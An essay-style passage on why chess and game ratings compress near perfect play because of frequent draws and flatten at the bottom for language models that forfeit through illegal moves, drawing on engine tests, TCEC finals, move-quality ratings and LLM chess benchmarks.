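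In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, while the best human team solved eleven, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by Willison (2025). GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the hardest on its ninth attempt. Harder problems would separate stronger models, but a problem's difficulty rating depends on which humans solve it. If none do, the results show only that the problem was too hard for those contestants, and it cannot be rated on the human-based scale.

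### Ratings from the moves themselves

Regan's Intrinsic Performance Rating estimates a chess player's skill from the moves they choose. A game has only one result but dozens of moves, and an engine can evaluate each move regardless of who played it. A strong engine, Rybka 3, first evaluates nearly every legal move in each position. A statistical model then estimates how skilled a player would have to be to choose the engine's top-ranked move as often as this player did, and to lose as much value through errors. Regan fitted the model to thousands of games by humans rated from 1600 to 2700, so it can rate a machine's moves on the human scale even if the machine never played a human.

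| Match | Engine's score | Engine's move rating | Human's move rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1996 | 2 out of 6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3½ out of 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| Hydra–Adams, 2005 | 5½ out of 6 | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 4 out of 6 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |

The margins are two standard errors, and they are wide even though each player made more than 150 moves in each match. The 1996 match is the most awkward for the method, because Garry Kasparov won it 4–2 but his moves were rated 305 points below Deep Blue's. Chance could almost account for that. Another reason may be that the method gives a machine credit for playing like another machine, since Regan says that his ratings really measure similarity to the chess engine Rybka 3. He also says that they measure accuracy more than the difficulty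 of the problems a player sets for the opponent.

The strength of the judging engine also limits the method. In the seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025), Regan rates his engine at about 3100 to 3200 as he runs it, and warns that any estimate above 3100 needs other evidence. When he extended two of his measures to perfect play, agreeing with the engine on every move corresponded to a rating above 5000, but making no errors corresponded to only 3193 on one set of games, even though both should describe the same player. Move quality therefore works well for telling a grandmaster from an engine, but poorly for measuring how far above 3100 an engine is.

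XPAR, a newer rating based on move-by-move analysis, covers human players. Javokhir Sindarov is first on the 8 November 2026 list in ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026), with an XPAR of 2898 and an Elo rating of 2778. Carlsen has an XPAR of 2858 and an Elo rating of 2841, but his XPAR interval runs from 2772 to 2944 because he had played only 33 counted games. All of the top 48 players except Hikaru Nakamura have a higher XPAR than Elo rating. This is partly because the list is ordered by XPAR, so players whom XPAR happens to overrate are more likely to appear near the top. The two scales may also be offset from each other, or the Elo ratings of leading players may have become too low.

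### Drift in human ratings

The level of play that a given human rating represents can change over time. In rating deflation, players end up with lower ratings than equally skilled players had in the past. New players, many of them children, enter the system with low ratings and then improve faster than their ratings rise. Established players lose points to them despite playing as well as before.

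One way to detect this is to measure move quality. ChessBase's *The Elo ratings* compares players with similar ratings in different years by their average centipawn loss, the value their moves gave away in hundredths of a pawn. The loss hardly changed between 1993 and 2004, but it fell after FIDE lowered its minimum rating to 1600 and many more young players joined the list. Players with a given rating were then playing more accurately than before. This could also have happened if all players had improved together, since ratings measure only the differences between them. Either way, a machine would need to play better than before to earn the same human rating.

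FIDE tried to reverse the deflation in March 2024, mostly by adopting changes that the statistician Jeff Sonas had proposed. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) explains the reasoning. The change raised the lowest ratings to a new minimum of 1400. Evidence on whether it worked is mixed. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) found that the average rating was still falling by about one point a month in June 2025, and that the top 1% had also declined. But about 3,500 new players were joining each month. Weak newcomers lower the average and, by lengthening the list, bring lower-rated players into the top 1%, even if nobody else's rating changes. Regan's comparison of ratings with move quality avoids this problem. He concluded that FIDE's standard ratings had recovered sufficiently well, though only the January 2025 data clearly supported him.

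Ratings can also drift in one region and not another. Other notes from the University at Buffalo mention war, isolation and the pandemic as events that can separate ratings from skill. If a region's players were all rated 200 points too low, their games against each other would look normal, and the error would show only in games against outsiders.

Engine rating lists do not adjust when human ratings inflate or deflate. An engine rating calibrated against human players in 1990 or 2005 stays on that year's scale. If human ratings have since deflated by 50 points, the engine's lead over today's players looks 50 points larger than it is.

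### What "superhuman by N points" can mean

A machine rated 600 Elo points above the best human should score about 97% against that player, counting a draw as half a win. Testing this directly takes many games. Twenty straight wins would be good evidence of a lead of at least about 320 points, and 100 straight wins would raise that figure only to about 600. Measuring a 910-point lead with a standard error of 50 points would take about 2,300 games, assuming no draws.

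A shorter match of 100 games would probably rule out at least one of the three assumptions about Stockfish's rating, under which Carlsen would be expected to score half a point, three points or eight points. Nobody has organised such a match. Handicap matches need fewer games, because giving the machine less thinking time or removing one of its pawns can bring the score close to even. Someone then has to convert the handicap into Elo points, and its value may depend on the players.

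Without such games, the figure usually comes from adding up rating gaps between engines, and evidence from Kaufman and the Lichess bots suggests that those gaps shrink when the opponents are human. "Superhuman by 900 points" then accurately describes how engines score against a chain of other engines but overestimates how they would score against Carlsen. The claim that a machine would beat every human in a long match needs much less support. For chess engines, it holds under every conversion in the table, including the one that cuts Stockfish's lead to 414 points.

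## Why ratings flatten at the top

A perfect chess player would never turn a won position into a draw or a drawn position into a loss, and no extra ability could improve on that. Chess is unsolved, but most experts expect perfect play to end in a draw. If they are right, a perfect player can win only when the opponent makes a losing mistake. The opponent can avoid losing without always finding the best move, as long as every move keeps the position drawn.

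Chess engines traditionally score positions in pawns. A contributor to *ELO rating*, a Lichess forum discussion, estimates that White starts about 0.2 pawns ahead and that a win becomes likely only when one side's advantage reaches roughly 1.0 pawns. According to the contributor, a modern engine on good hardware rarely makes enough small errors to fall that far behind, even against an opponent that makes none.

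### How draws shrink a lead

Suppose the weaker of two players never wins, but draws a share d of the games. The weaker player's expected score is d/2 and the stronger player's is 1 − d/2, so the odds are (2 − d) to d. The rating gap is therefore

`gap = 400 × log10((2 − d) / d)`

If two players draw half their games and the stronger one wins the rest, the rating gap is 191 points. At 90 per cent draws it is 35 points, and at 98 per cent it is 7. These are the largest gaps possible at each draw rate, since any win by the weaker player would reduce them. As the draw rate approaches 100 per cent, the gap approaches zero, even if the stronger player is perfect and the weaker one is not.

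*How strong are computer chess players* (2019) gives the example of a player who beats another 12–0 with 123,765 draws. By the Elo formula, the lead is about three hundredths of a point. Yet the winner is almost certainly the better player, because between equal players, a given player would win all twelve decisive games in only one of 4,096 such matches. In *Throwing out draws to calculate Elo* (2020), engine developers also distinguished the size of a lead from the confidence that there is one. Draws reduce the size of the lead but have little effect on that confidence.

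Games without draws, such as Hex, don't compress ratings in this way. One mistake can lose the game, so a nearly perfect player may still lose regularly to a perfect one.

### Draw rates among the best players

*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate at up to 65–75 per cent for elite humans and 95 per cent for top engines. The engine figure varies with the opponents, the openings and the time allowed. When a tester played Stockfish 18 against other leading engines for *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, 62 per cent of the 27,000 games were drawn.

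Draws are most common in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and can usually consult engines. *ELO rating* includes one contributor's count of 126 draws and no decisive games in the World Championship that began in 2022. The 2024 Candidates event had 136 draws and one decisive game, which the contributor blamed on an inexplicable blunder.

Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, studied 149,731 correspondence games between players rated 50 points apart. The log-odds of a draw rose almost in a straight line with the players' average rating, then levelled off slightly at the top, where about 95 per cent of games are drawn. At that draw rate, a 50-point Elo lead cannot last. The leader's expected score is 0.57, but a player who draws 95 per cent of games and wins the rest scores only 0.525. On average, the leader would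 lose points until the gap fell to 17.

The International Correspondence Chess Federation replaced its Elo system with Glickman's in 2023. If White's advantage is left out, Glickman's model makes the chances of the three results proportional to

`A wins: exp(θA)`

`B wins: exp(θB)`

`draw: exp(β0 + (1 + β1) × (θA + θB) / 2)`

Here θA and θB are the players' strengths, β0 sets how common draws are overall, and a positive β1 makes them more common as the average strength rises. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins depends only on θA − θB, however many games are drawn. Under the ordinary Elo formula, a player who wins 4 per cent of games, loses 1 per cent and draws the rest leads by 10 points, whereas the 4-to-1 ratio of wins to losses corresponds to a lead of 241 points.

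### Unbalanced openings

Organisers of engine tournaments kept the usual scoring and changed the starting positions. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the two best engines meet in a final of 100 games. According to the table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish drew 81 games in each of the two finals it won in 2019. In the 2026 final, it drew only 36, although engines had become much stronger.

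TCEC now starts games from openings that give one side a clear advantage. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports a draw rate of 47 per cent with openings chosen by Jeroen Noomen. The engines had almost no influence on the opening and played each one twice, swapping sides. The best openings for this purpose lie near the border between a draw and a win, where a small error by either side can change the result.

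The choice of openings has a large effect on ratings. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, gives results for Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14, with 60 seconds per player and 0.6 seconds added for each move. Stockfish 17 led by 72 points in games from balanced openings and by 164 in games from unbalanced ones. The programs and the thinking time were the same, so neither figure can be treated as the single correct rating gap between them.

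The larger figure also measures a somewhat different skill. It depends on how well an engine turns an advantage it was given into a win, and how well it defends a bad position it might never have entered. It hardly reflects the engine's ability to choose a sound opening, which is part of ordinary chess.

Unbalanced openings do not remove the ceiling either. *ELO rating* argues that ratings based on them have no theoretical limit, though suitable openings become harder to find. But if the weaker engine never loses from the better side of an opening, the stronger engine can at most win from the better side and draw from the worse one. That scores 1½ out of 2, a lead of 191 rating points. Stockfish 17 was already close to that limit. It won 81 per cent of its 35,840 pairs of games by exactly 1½ to ½, and won both games in fewer than 4 per cent. Winning both games is also unusual in TCEC finals.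 *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes one case, in which Stockfish won both because its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, ran out of time in a drawn position.

An opening can also be so unbalanced that either engine can win from the better side. Each then wins once, and the pair of games ends level. Pohl, an engine tester, compiled a rating list using unbalanced openings, and 39 per cent of its 60,000 pairs ended level. Half of those pairs were two draws, and the other half were one win each.

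### Normalized Elo

Engine developers mostly want to know whether a change has made their program better, and how many games they will need to find out. Ordinary Elo is a poor guide to that, because a 7-point lead is much easier to detect when nearly all games are draws. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the measure that the project's testing system uses instead. Normalized Elo compares the lead in expected score with the random variation in results:

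`normalized Elo = (800 / ln 10) × (s − ½) / σ`

In this formula, s is the stronger player's expected score and σ is the standard deviation of the result of one game. The constant, about 347, makes normalized Elo agree with ordinary Elo for small leads in a game without draws. When draws are common, σ is smaller, so the same lead in score gives a higher normalized Elo. If the weaker player never wins, the formula simplifies to 347 × √((1 − d)/d), where d is the fraction of games drawn.

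| Share of draws | Expected score of the stronger player | Lead in ordinary Elo | Lead in normalized Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.750 | 191 | 347 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 89 | 201 |
| 90% | 0.550 | 35 | 116 |
| 95% | 0.525 | 17 | 80 |
| 98% | 0.510 | 7 | 50 |

When 98 per cent of games are drawn, about 200 games are enough to put a 7-point Elo lead two standard errors above zero, compared with about 10,000 in a game without draws. A lead in normalized Elo still falls to zero as draws approach 100 per cent, but more slowly than a lead in ordinary Elo.

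The testing system also treats each pair of games as one result with five possible scores, from 0 to 2. If an opening is so one-sided that White always wins, the results of individual games vary widely, but every pair ends 1–1. Scoring pairs removes the variation caused by the opening, so tests need fewer games.

*Useful data* recommends another measure, normalized game pair Elo, for comparing two engines:

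`100 × log10((2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½))`

This formula leaves out level pairs, and its results depend much less on the openings. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 at two speeds.

| Time per player | Openings | Lead in ordinary Elo | Lead in game pair Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Balanced | 108 | 155 |
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | 165 | 185 |
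| 60 seconds | Balanced | 72 | 205 |
| 60 seconds | Unbalanced | 164 | 221 |

With more time, both engines played better, and 62 per cent of the pairs from balanced openings ended level, up from 45 per cent. The ordinary Elo lead shrank by a third, while the game pair lead grew. But a perfect player would never lose a pair, so its game pair Elo lead would be infinite as soon as it won one. Predicting a match score from game pair Elo also requires the number of level pairs.

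A third way to measure the difference is by how much extra time the weaker engine needs to match the stronger one. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 at the faster speed and 16 times as long at the slower one. This measure doesn't depend on any rating formula. But part of the rise from 6 to 16 may be because extra time helps less at slower speeds, not because Stockfish 17's advantage grew.

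### Estimates of the highest possible rating

Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no chess player or program will ever be rated above about 4000. He reasons that a program that calculates deeply enough can steer any game to a draw, so no opponent can gain points from it. This is a reason to expect a ceiling, but he gives no calculation that puts it at 4000, and other people have reached very different figures.

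| Basis of the estimate | Rating of a perfect player |
|---|---|
| A Lichess forum contributor's judgement, for slow games from the normal start | about 3400 |
| Draw rates among engines around 2010, according to one of Friedel's readers | 3700–3800 |
| Friedel's judgement | about 4000 |
| A straight line through engines' draw rates | about 4400 |
| The shrinking value of extra thinking time | about 4450 |
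| A straight line through human and engine draw rates | about 5240 |
| A constant gain from each extra half-move of search | about 6870 |
| Upper bound from random choice among sensible moves | about 10,600 |

Because these figures are not all on the same scale, the engine already rated 4101 on the Fischer Random list described earlier neither refutes Friedel nor is shown to be nearly perfect. Progress between versions is just as hard to interpret. Stockfish 17, 18 and 19 gained up to 46, 46 and 44 points over the previous version, according to their release notes, with no sign of a slowdown. But the Lichess contributor says that Stockfish has gained no more than 5 points since version 14 in slow games from the normal starting position. Both could be true, since draws compress the gains much more in slow, balanced games.

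The estimates from draw rates use a method elpapa suggested in *Perfect play*, a thread on TalkChess, a forum for engine developers. It involves plotting engines' draw rates against their ratings and extending the line to 100 per cent draws. A member called megamau did this with CCRL data for engines playing opponents close to their own level, and a straight line reached 100 per cent at about 4400. Laskos, whose conversion between engine and human ratings appeared earlier, had already estimated 4450 from the diminishing value of extra thinking time. He considered the agreement encouraging, but put the plausible range at 3800 to 5000. Jeremy Rutman's line, which includes human players, reaches 100 per cent at about 5240.

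These answers depend largely on the choice of a straight line. Glickman found that the *log-odds* of a draw rose in a roughly straight line, which becomes an S-shaped curve when converted to percentages. That curve approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it, so it has no crossing point.

Draw rates also depend on more than strength:

- Related engines tend to judge positions alike, and Laskos suspected that this inflated the draw rate among the strongest engines in the CCRL data.
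- Human players take more risks when a win is worth much more than a draw, as *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* notes of the 2026 Candidates Tournament.
- TCEC's draw rate fell by more than half while its engines improved, because the openings changed.
- In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), the draw rate rose from 1.1 to 16.2 per cent as Stockfish's strength setting went from 1320 to 2500. The pattern did not reappear on different hardware with a newly written program to run the games.

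The estimate of 6870 is based on how far ahead an engine searches. In 2013, Ferreira had the engine Houdini play itself at depths of 6 to 20 half-moves and found that each extra half-move was worth about 66 points. At that rate, going from 20 half-moves to 80, about the length of a typical human game, would add nearly 4,000 points. But the gain shrinks as depth increases. In a more recent copy of *Useful data*, Stockfish gains 191 points going from 7 half-moves to 8, and 52 going from 17 to 18. If the gains kept shrinking at the rate seen between depths 13 and 18, all depth beyond 18 would add only about 430 points. Draws don't account for the whole decline, because the normalized Elo gain also fell, from 263 to 105.

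The upper bound comes from assuming that chess is a draw and considering a player who chooses at random among three sensible moves in every position. If at least one of the three always holds the draw, this player has at least a (1/3)^40 chance of holding it for 40 moves. The player's expected score against a perfect player is therefore at least half of that, about 4 × 10^−20, which means a rating gap of at most 7,750 points. Carlsen is surely stronger than the random player, so adding his peak rating of 2882 to this gap gives the upper bound.

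The 7,750-point bound is uncertain. With games of 64 moves instead of 40, it rises to about 15,200, and a perfect player might deliberately prolong games to give its opponent more chances to go wrong. If the random player ever faced a position where the only saving move was one it would reject as absurd, such as a queen sacrifice, its chance could be zero and there would be no bound. In most positions, though, several moves probably hold the draw, which would put the true gap far below 7,750. The calculation also assumes that the Elo formula holds at odds that no match could ever test.

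Uri Blass, another member of the forum, later pointed out in *Perfect play* that many different players would count as perfect. One might choose at random among all the moves that keep a draw, including moves that look terrible and put no pressure on the opponent. A strong engine would easily draw against it, and if it drew nearly every game in a pool with an average rating of 3700, its own rating would be close to 3700. Another perfect player might always choose the drawing move that its opponent was most likely to answer badly. It would win far more games and have a higher rating, even though the two players would always draw with each other.

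### A ladder of opponents against a direct match

The same perfect player can get different ratings depending on who else is in the pool. Suppose five players of increasing strength play a game in which the better player always wins with White and draws with Black. The stronger player in any pairing then scores 75 per cent, whether the two are neighbours or at opposite ends of the list.

| Games used for the ratings | Gap between the first and last players |
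|---|---|
| Only the direct match | 191 points |
| All pairs equally often | about 323 points |
| Only neighbouring players | 763 points |

Each player added between the first and last would add 191 points to the sum of the gaps between neighbours, while the score in the direct match between first and last would stay at 75 per cent. The gaps don't add up because draws prevent a large difference in skill from producing a higher score than a small one. This can happen without any player having an unusual style, and the results contain no cycles.

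In April 2020, two members of a Go forum, lightvector and moha, discussed a case like this in *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*. Lightvector had described a model game with many levels of skill very close to perfect play, each scoring 75 per cent against the next. Prompted by moha, lightvector agreed that if the game allowed draws, the strongest player would still score only 75 per cent against the weakest, and that Elo would fit the results badly. In Go, White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. Lightvector pointed out that moving the komi half a point away from its fair value, which rules out draws, would greatly widen the range of ratings even though the players and their strategies were the same. Unbalanced openings have much the same effect in chess.

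Chess engines may not have reached this stage. When Stockfish 14 played copies of itself with one, two, four, eight and 16 seconds per move, the gains from the four doublings added up to about 112 points, and a direct match between one second and 16 seconds gave a gap of 121. For another engine, Komodo Dragon 2.5, the figures were 154 and 185. In both cases the direct gap was at least as large as the sum of the smaller gaps, the opposite of what happens in the five-player example. But these were very fast games, and the result could differ at slower speeds, where draws are more common.

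### Whether frequent draws mean near-perfect play

All the estimates based on draw rates assume that players who always draw are close to perfect. The programmer H. G. Muller objected to this assumption in the same TalkChess thread. A run of draws shows only that the difference between the two players' errors is too small to push the game out of the drawn range. Two copies of a mediocre engine with the same blind spots could draw very often.

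Matches at time odds, in which one copy of an engine gets more time than the other, can test whether the engine already plays almost perfectly. If it does, extra time would gain it almost nothing. At one second per move, Stockfish 14 drew 84 per cent of its games against a copy with two seconds. Against a copy with 16 times as long, it scored only 33 per cent. It therefore still had a good deal of room for improvement, despite its many draws at nearly equal speeds.

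Older results in *Useful data* show the same thing at a slower speed. Two copies of Stockfish that differed only in their access to endgame tables drew 71 per cent of 25,892 games at 60 seconds each. But when one copy had eight times as long as the other, it won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. Eight times the thinking time doesn't guarantee perfect moves either. When Stockfish 14 had eight minutes against Stockfish 17's one, 92 per cent of the pairs from balanced openings ended level, but Stockfish 17 won 2,169 of the other pairs and lost 722.

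The evidence is mixed on whether extra time helps newer engines less. In one set of tests, 20 per cent more time added 28 to 39 points for every version from Stockfish 5 to Stockfish 17.1, with no clear decline among the recent ones. In an earlier tournament of very fast games from unbalanced openings, the same increase added 38 points for Stockfish 7 but only 25 for Stockfish 15.

Time odds can show that the player with less time makes mistakes that matter, but not how far the other player is from perfection. They are also hard to apply to correspondence chess, where players already have days for each move. If the true share of decisive games in its 2022 World Championship had been above 2.4 per cent, a run of 126 draws would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. At that draw rate, the stronger player's average rating lead can be at most about 8 points. Such results could come from perfect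 players or from imperfect ones whose errors were almost never large enough to lose.

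## Why ratings flatten at the bottom

Weak players lose to every competent opponent, so those losses can't be used to rank them. If two beginners who are 1,200 and 1,600 points below a club player each played that player a hundred times, both would most likely lose every game. Neither would then have a finite Bradley–Terry rating, because neither would have scored a point.

Weaker opponents can separate the two beginners. The weakest opponent in common use is a program that picks legal moves at random. But a language model can do worse than random play, because it has to write out its moves and may forfeit the game if one is illegal or the software can't read it. A model that forfeits every game this way scores zero even against a random player, however well it can evaluate positions. If two such models played each other, White would lose every game because White moves first. Ratings near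 the floor therefore mix the ability to produce legal moves with the ability to choose good ones.

### Games against a random player

In *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), each model played Black in 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. On its turn, the model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move, using a fixed wording for each. It lost the game if it gave three invalid replies in a row or went through ten exchanges without moving. Games still unfinished after 100 moves by both sides counted as draws.

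Thirty-five models scored zero, and all their losses came from failing to follow the instructions. The table shows how games ended for the 44 models that scored above zero. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| Result for the language model | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
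| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |

Only reasoning models scored above 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3 won every game at medium reasoning effort. At low effort, it won 90 per cent of its games and drew the rest.

The other models' scores are a poor measure of chess skill. In a larger set of games, one version of GPT-4 scored 48.5 per cent because 97 per cent of its games reached the move limit. It could play legally for 100 moves but couldn't force checkmate against an opponent that wasn't trying to stop it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21.6 per cent, mainly because it forfeited 55 per cent of its games. The gap between the two scores is equivalent to about 214 Elo points, nearly all of it due to forfeits.

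### Forfeits, retries and lists of legal moves

A small change in the rules on illegal moves can greatly change results. The table shows how often a model would forfeit a 40-move game if every attempt at a move had the same chance of being legal, independently of the others.

| Chance that an attempt is legal | No retry | One retry | Two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 87% | 10% | 0.5% |
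| 80% | 99.99% | 80% | 27% |
| 50% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.5% |

A model that makes legal moves 95 per cent of the time could look hopeless under a rule that allows no retries and competent under one that does. Retries help less if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

In the games used for chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a model gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. GPT-3.5 Turbo's first attempts were legal only 47.8 per cent of the time, and it won 15 of 299 games. We can learn almost nothing about the quality of its legal moves from its rating of −500. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues a text rather than chatting, made legal first attempts 99.6 per cent of the time and has a rating of 1643.

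Kolasani and colleagues also varied the information models received. With the usual rules, o4-mini at low effort scored 73.3 per cent against the random player. When the prompt contained the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose one, it scored 96.7 per cent. Its implied Elo lead rose from 176 points to 585, although the second figure depends on a single dropped point in 30 games. Removing the list of legal moves cut Grok 3 Mini's score at low effort from 63.3 to 36.7 per cent, which moved it from 95 Elo points above the random player to 95 below.

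Another experiment paired DeepSeek-R1, which often broke the format, with models that followed instructions better, one of which wrote the final reply. The combination finished every game and scored 62.9 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 alone. Much of DeepSeek-R1's poor result therefore came from how it reported its moves. Providing a list of legal moves is a more debatable form of help, since knowing where a piece can go is part of playing chess.

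### Games against a graded engine

Models that did well against the random player then played Dragon, a chess engine with 25 skill levels. According to the engine's documentation, level 1 has a Chess.com rating of about 250, and each further level adds 125 points. o3 played 197 games at low effort, all as Black.

Kolasani and colleagues kept the engine's ratings fixed and found that o3's expected points equalled its actual points, 122.5 out of 197, at a rating of about 723. They added 35 points because Black is at a disadvantage, which gave 758. The last two columns below show the results of applying the same formula to each level separately.

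| Dragon level | Assigned rating | Games | o3's score | Score predicted by the overall fit | o3's rating from this level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 33 | 81.8% | 94% | 546 |
| 2 | 375 | 33 | 72.7% | 88% | 580 |
| 3 | 500 | 33 | 75.8% | 78% | 733 |
| 4 | 625 | 33 | 68.2% | 64% | 792 |
| 5 | 750 | 32 | 71.9% | 46% | 948 |
| 10 | 1375 | 33 | 3.0% | 2% | 808 |

The usual formula gives 758 a 95 per cent margin of error of about 65 points either way, but this is too narrow because 758 is a compromise between estimates 400 points apart. From level 1 to level 5, the engine's assigned rating rises by 500 points while o3's score hardly falls. The low levels may be closer in strength than their ratings suggest, or o3 may fail to win some games because it makes errors that even the weakest level can exploit.

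One set of ratings puts o3 at 758, a little above the average Chess.com user's 611. It puts a player that moves at random at −122, based on 1,000 games against each of the four lowest opponent levels. On chessbenchllm's list, o3 is rated 1334 and the random player 400. The two ratings for o3 differ by 576 points, but its lead over the random player is similar, at 880 points in the first set and 934 in the second.

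### Illegal moves and move quality

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested language models on single moves instead of whole games. They used 500 well-known positions, 500 reached after ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces placed at random. An engine measured how much value each move lost, in hundredths of a pawn, capped at 1,000. An illegal move counted as the full 1,000 because it loses the game.

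| Model | Illegal moves | Average loss | Part of the loss due to illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.7% | 808 | 747 |
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 540 | 415 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 33.8% | 464 | 338 |

By this measure, all three models did worse than a random player in every group of positions, with the single exception of GPT-5 in the well-known positions. The comparison is harsh on the models because the random player chooses only among legal moves and so never incurs the penalty.

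When Pleiss and colleagues left out illegal moves, GPT-5 lost an average of 0.26 pawns in well-known positions, about a quarter of the random player's loss. In scattered positions, none of the three models did better than random. Even this comparison may overstate the models' skill, since they could be more likely to find a legal move in positions where a good move is also easy to see.

More reasoning helped a great deal. Including illegal moves, GPT-5's average loss at moderate effort was 12 in well-known positions and 299 in scattered ones. Newer models showed the same contrast at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2 per cent of well-known positions and 51.6 per cent of scattered ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2 per cent and 72.0 per cent. The same model can play the opening respectably and still perform at the floor in an unfamiliar position.

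### The rating of a model that lost every game

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built a system called Queen by connecting a small language model to a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead, and extra layers let the language model use its internal representation of a position. Queen first learned to answer questions about the board, then to imitate explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, it learned from its own analysis over seven rounds.

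Queen reached an estimated Lichess rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's blitz rating of 2730. A version that received the position as text, without the engine's network, was rated 514. Bhaskar and colleagues tested that version straight after the imitation stage, when the version with the network was rated 1782, so the fair comparison is between 514 and 1782.

Even the gap between 1782 and 514 is mostly an artefact. Each model played 32 games against eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1782 should score about two and a half points in those games. The version without the network scored none, so a difference of about two and a half game points became a difference of 1,268 rating points. Assuming no draws, any player rated below about 1,800 would have at least a 5 per cent chance of losing all 32 games. The games therefore give only an upper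 limit on the model's strength, and 514 is the value the method gives to a player with no points.

Two other models lost every game and got the same rating. One was a version of Queen that had skipped the questions about the board, and the other was C1-4B, a chess-trained language model of similar size. Their first moves in 1,000 tactical puzzles show how different the three were:

| Model | Rating | First move not a serious mistake |
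|---|---|---|
| Queen after the imitation stage | 1782 | 73.9% |
| C1-4B | 514 | 43.2% |
| Queen without the engine's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Queen without the questions about the board | 514 | 1.3% |

The puzzles confirm that the network made a large difference, which the games alone could not show.

### Ways to measure weak players

Scores for individual moves are useful at the bottom of the scale because they still vary when players lose every game. In Kolasani and colleagues' games, GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31.3 per cent of its moves and o4-mini at medium effort on 4.2 per cent. But the scoring rule needs to reward partial improvement. Epoch AI tests models on puzzles that ask for the single best move. The best score among human players, most of whom were rated between 1700 and 2400, was 75 per cent. A weak player could improve from terrible moves to second-best ones without gaining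 a point on these puzzles. It is also hard to predict game results from move scores, since one blunder may undo 30 good moves.

Partial credit is another option. The half point for reaching move 100 in LLM Chess rewards a model for staying within the rules, but it treats a model that is a queen ahead the same as one that is a queen behind. An engine could judge the final position instead. Kolasani and colleagues grade single moves with a formula from Lichess that could serve this purpose:

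`winning chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × lead in hundredths of a pawn))`

A model three pawns ahead at the move limit would then get 0.75 points instead of 0.5. That may be too generous to a model that can't deliver checkmate.

Weak models can still be rated from game results if they play weak opponents with known ratings. chessbenchllm uses opponents with fixed ratings: the random player at 400, two Maia networks trained to imitate human players at 1628 and 1816, and a stronger engine called Eubos at 2357. The gap between the random player and the weaker Maia network is more than 1,200 points. A model near the middle of that gap should beat the random player and lose to the Maia network nearly every time, so its rating depends heavily on games against other models.

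The random player's rating of 400 is also a convention, chosen because it is the lowest Lichess allows. Seventy of the 141 entries on the list are below it. The list is meant to have no minimum, because many early models would otherwise share one rating despite clear differences between them. However, three models with win rates between 5 and 12 per cent are all rated exactly −500, so the calculation may impose a limit.

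### General models in late 2026

The best general models are now far above the floor in ordinary games. These are some of chessbenchllm's ratings, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets:

| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
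| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is rated about 900 points above o3. According to the site, Gemini's rating converts to roughly 2130 on the FIDE scale, the level of a very strong club player, but models would probably do worse against humans, who are better at exploiting systematic weaknesses.

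Ratings depend heavily on the reasoning setting. GPT-5 is rated 1085 at medium effort and 201 at minimal effort, which is below random play. Estimates for the same model can also differ between sources. Bhaskar and colleagues rate Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to its chessbenchllm rating, but they rate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, compared with 1587 on chessbenchllm.

### Caps and minimum ratings in human chess

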